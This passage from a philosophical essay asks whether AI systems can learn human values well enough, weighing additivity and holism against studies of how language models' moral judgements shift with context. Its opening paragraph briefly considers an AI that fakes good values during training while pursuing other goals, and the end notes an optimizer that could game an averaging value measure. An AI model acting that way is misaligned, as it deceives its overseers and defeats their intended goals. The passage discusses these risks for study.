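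Accurate learning also doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue the values it has learned about. An AI could predict human judgements very well and use the predictions only to advance other goals. Grace accepts that a system that pretended to have the right values during training might have almost any values. This danger is serious but separate from fragility, since it would exist even if small errors in a goal were harmless.

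Additivity gives Grace's argument the most help. If value is a sum, whatever a system learns about pleasure in ordinary lives also applies to extraordinary ones, as long as its training covered the relevant amounts of pleasure, so training doesn't have to cover every combination of features. Some risk remains, because Model B's penalty for repetition appears only below 10 units of novelty, and a system trained without any lives that dull wouldn't learn about it. But any such life, happy or unhappy, would help to reveal the penalty, since it is the same in both.

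Constant polarity without additivity helps much less. A system might correctly learn that novelty improves every future, but that wouldn't be enough to determine whether removing novelty from a blissful future would eliminate 1% of its value or 99%.

Holism seems to both hurt and help Grace's argument. It makes predictions about unfamiliar futures less reliable, because a feature that has always counted in favour of something may stop doing so. But it is a bigger problem for anyone trying to write a goal by hand, who would have to think of every condition. Many philosophers sympathetic to Dancy describe moral knowledge as a trained ability to see what matters in a situation, without deducing it from principles. A network trained on millions of judgements looks more like that than a written list does, and it could pick up conditions that nobody had thought to state.

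McKeever and Ridge argue that this kind of skill is possible only if reasons, enablers and disablers are finite in number and operate in regular ways. If they are right, a network has a pattern to learn, although its training cases still have to reveal it. If they are wrong, it is hard to see why we should trust people or networks to judge futures very different from what they know.

### Studies of context in models' moral judgements

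To test whether a model treats reasons holistically, a researcher would have to keep one feature fixed and measure its contribution in several contexts. Most studies measure verdicts instead. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 language models dilemmas about breaking moral rules, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They then stated the benefits of breaking the rule explicitly, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims relatives of the decision-maker. Most of the changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

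An atomist can easily explain these shifts, since a family tie may simply be an additional reason to save the hostages. Sauter and Schirmer also changed one factor at a time, so they couldn't see how the factors interact. But a comparison with 132 people bears on Grace's optimism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people's answers on half of the original dilemmas, yet when the victims became family, its shifts had almost no correlation with theirs (0.09). A smaller model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, matched only 35% of the original answers, but its shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated much better with people's (0.61). So how well a model matched people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether it would respond to changes as they do.

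Preference models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer, provide a test closer to Dancy's reversals. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) reports that these models sometimes ignored added context. Training them on examples in which the context reverses the preference greatly improved their performance. This suggests that models can learn reversals from examples of them, though a reversed preference between two answers doesn't show that any single feature has changed from a reason for an answer to a reason against it.

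The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, who asked ten language models which of two people was morally better. Some comparisons described one act by each person, and others described two. The researchers used the models' 29,134 choices to rate 229 single acts and 160 pairs of acts with Elo, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. If the models judged people by adding up their acts, the ratings of the single acts should predict the ratings of the pairs.

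To a large extent they did, explaining 73% of the variance. But the models rated extreme virtue higher than the sums predicted. On the researchers' scale, running into a burning building to save a stranger is an extreme virtue, returning a lost wallet is a minor one, and punching a friend in an argument is a minor wrong. People with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong had almost the same summed ratings as people with two minor virtues (2119.0 and 2120.1), yet all ten models rated the first group higher, by 35 points on average. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of the time. Human participants were more divided, and agreed with the models in 62% of their choices on five comparisons of this kind.

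This is evidence against simple addition, and perhaps against constant weight. It isn't evidence against constant polarity, because the result doesn't require a virtue to have counted against anyone. But the study leaves open the possibility that people average rather than add, in which case a virtue could count against someone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pairs of acts can't distinguish adding from averaging, since the sum of two numbers is always twice their average.

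Suppose a rescue is worth 10 points and returning a wallet is worth 4. A judge who adds gives someone who did both 14 points, whereas a judge who averages gives them 7, less than for the rescue alone. For the second judge, returning the wallet raises the score of someone whose other acts are all worth less than 4 points but lowers the score of the rescuer, so its polarity changes by the removal test. Researchers could check whether models average in this way by asking them to compare a person known for one heroic act with a person known for the same act and a minor kindness. The answer would also matter for an AI system's goal, because an optimizer that rated futures by averaging could raise the rating of an excellent future by removing mildly good things from it.
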